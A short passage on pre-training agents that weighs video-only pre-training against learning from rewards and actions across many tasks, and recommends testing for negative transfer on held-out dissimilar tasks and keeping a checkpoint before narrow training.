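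The multi-task results make it harder to recommend Kim and colleagues' video-only pre-training for every unknown task. Nauman and colleagues' agents and NitroGen both showed positive transfer after learning from rewards or actions on a wide range of tasks. A developer with such data should probably use it and add prediction. If the data covers only a few tasks or comes only from experts, leaving out the actions and rewards is easier to defend.

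Because certainty is lowest for the largest changes, a developer should test for negative transfer directly by setting aside a few tasks that differ as much as possible from the rest. The developer can then compare the pre-trained agent on these tasks with the same network trained from scratch on equal data. Saving the model before any narrow training also helps, because the developer can return to it and adapt it again if the specialised version does worse on the distant tasks.
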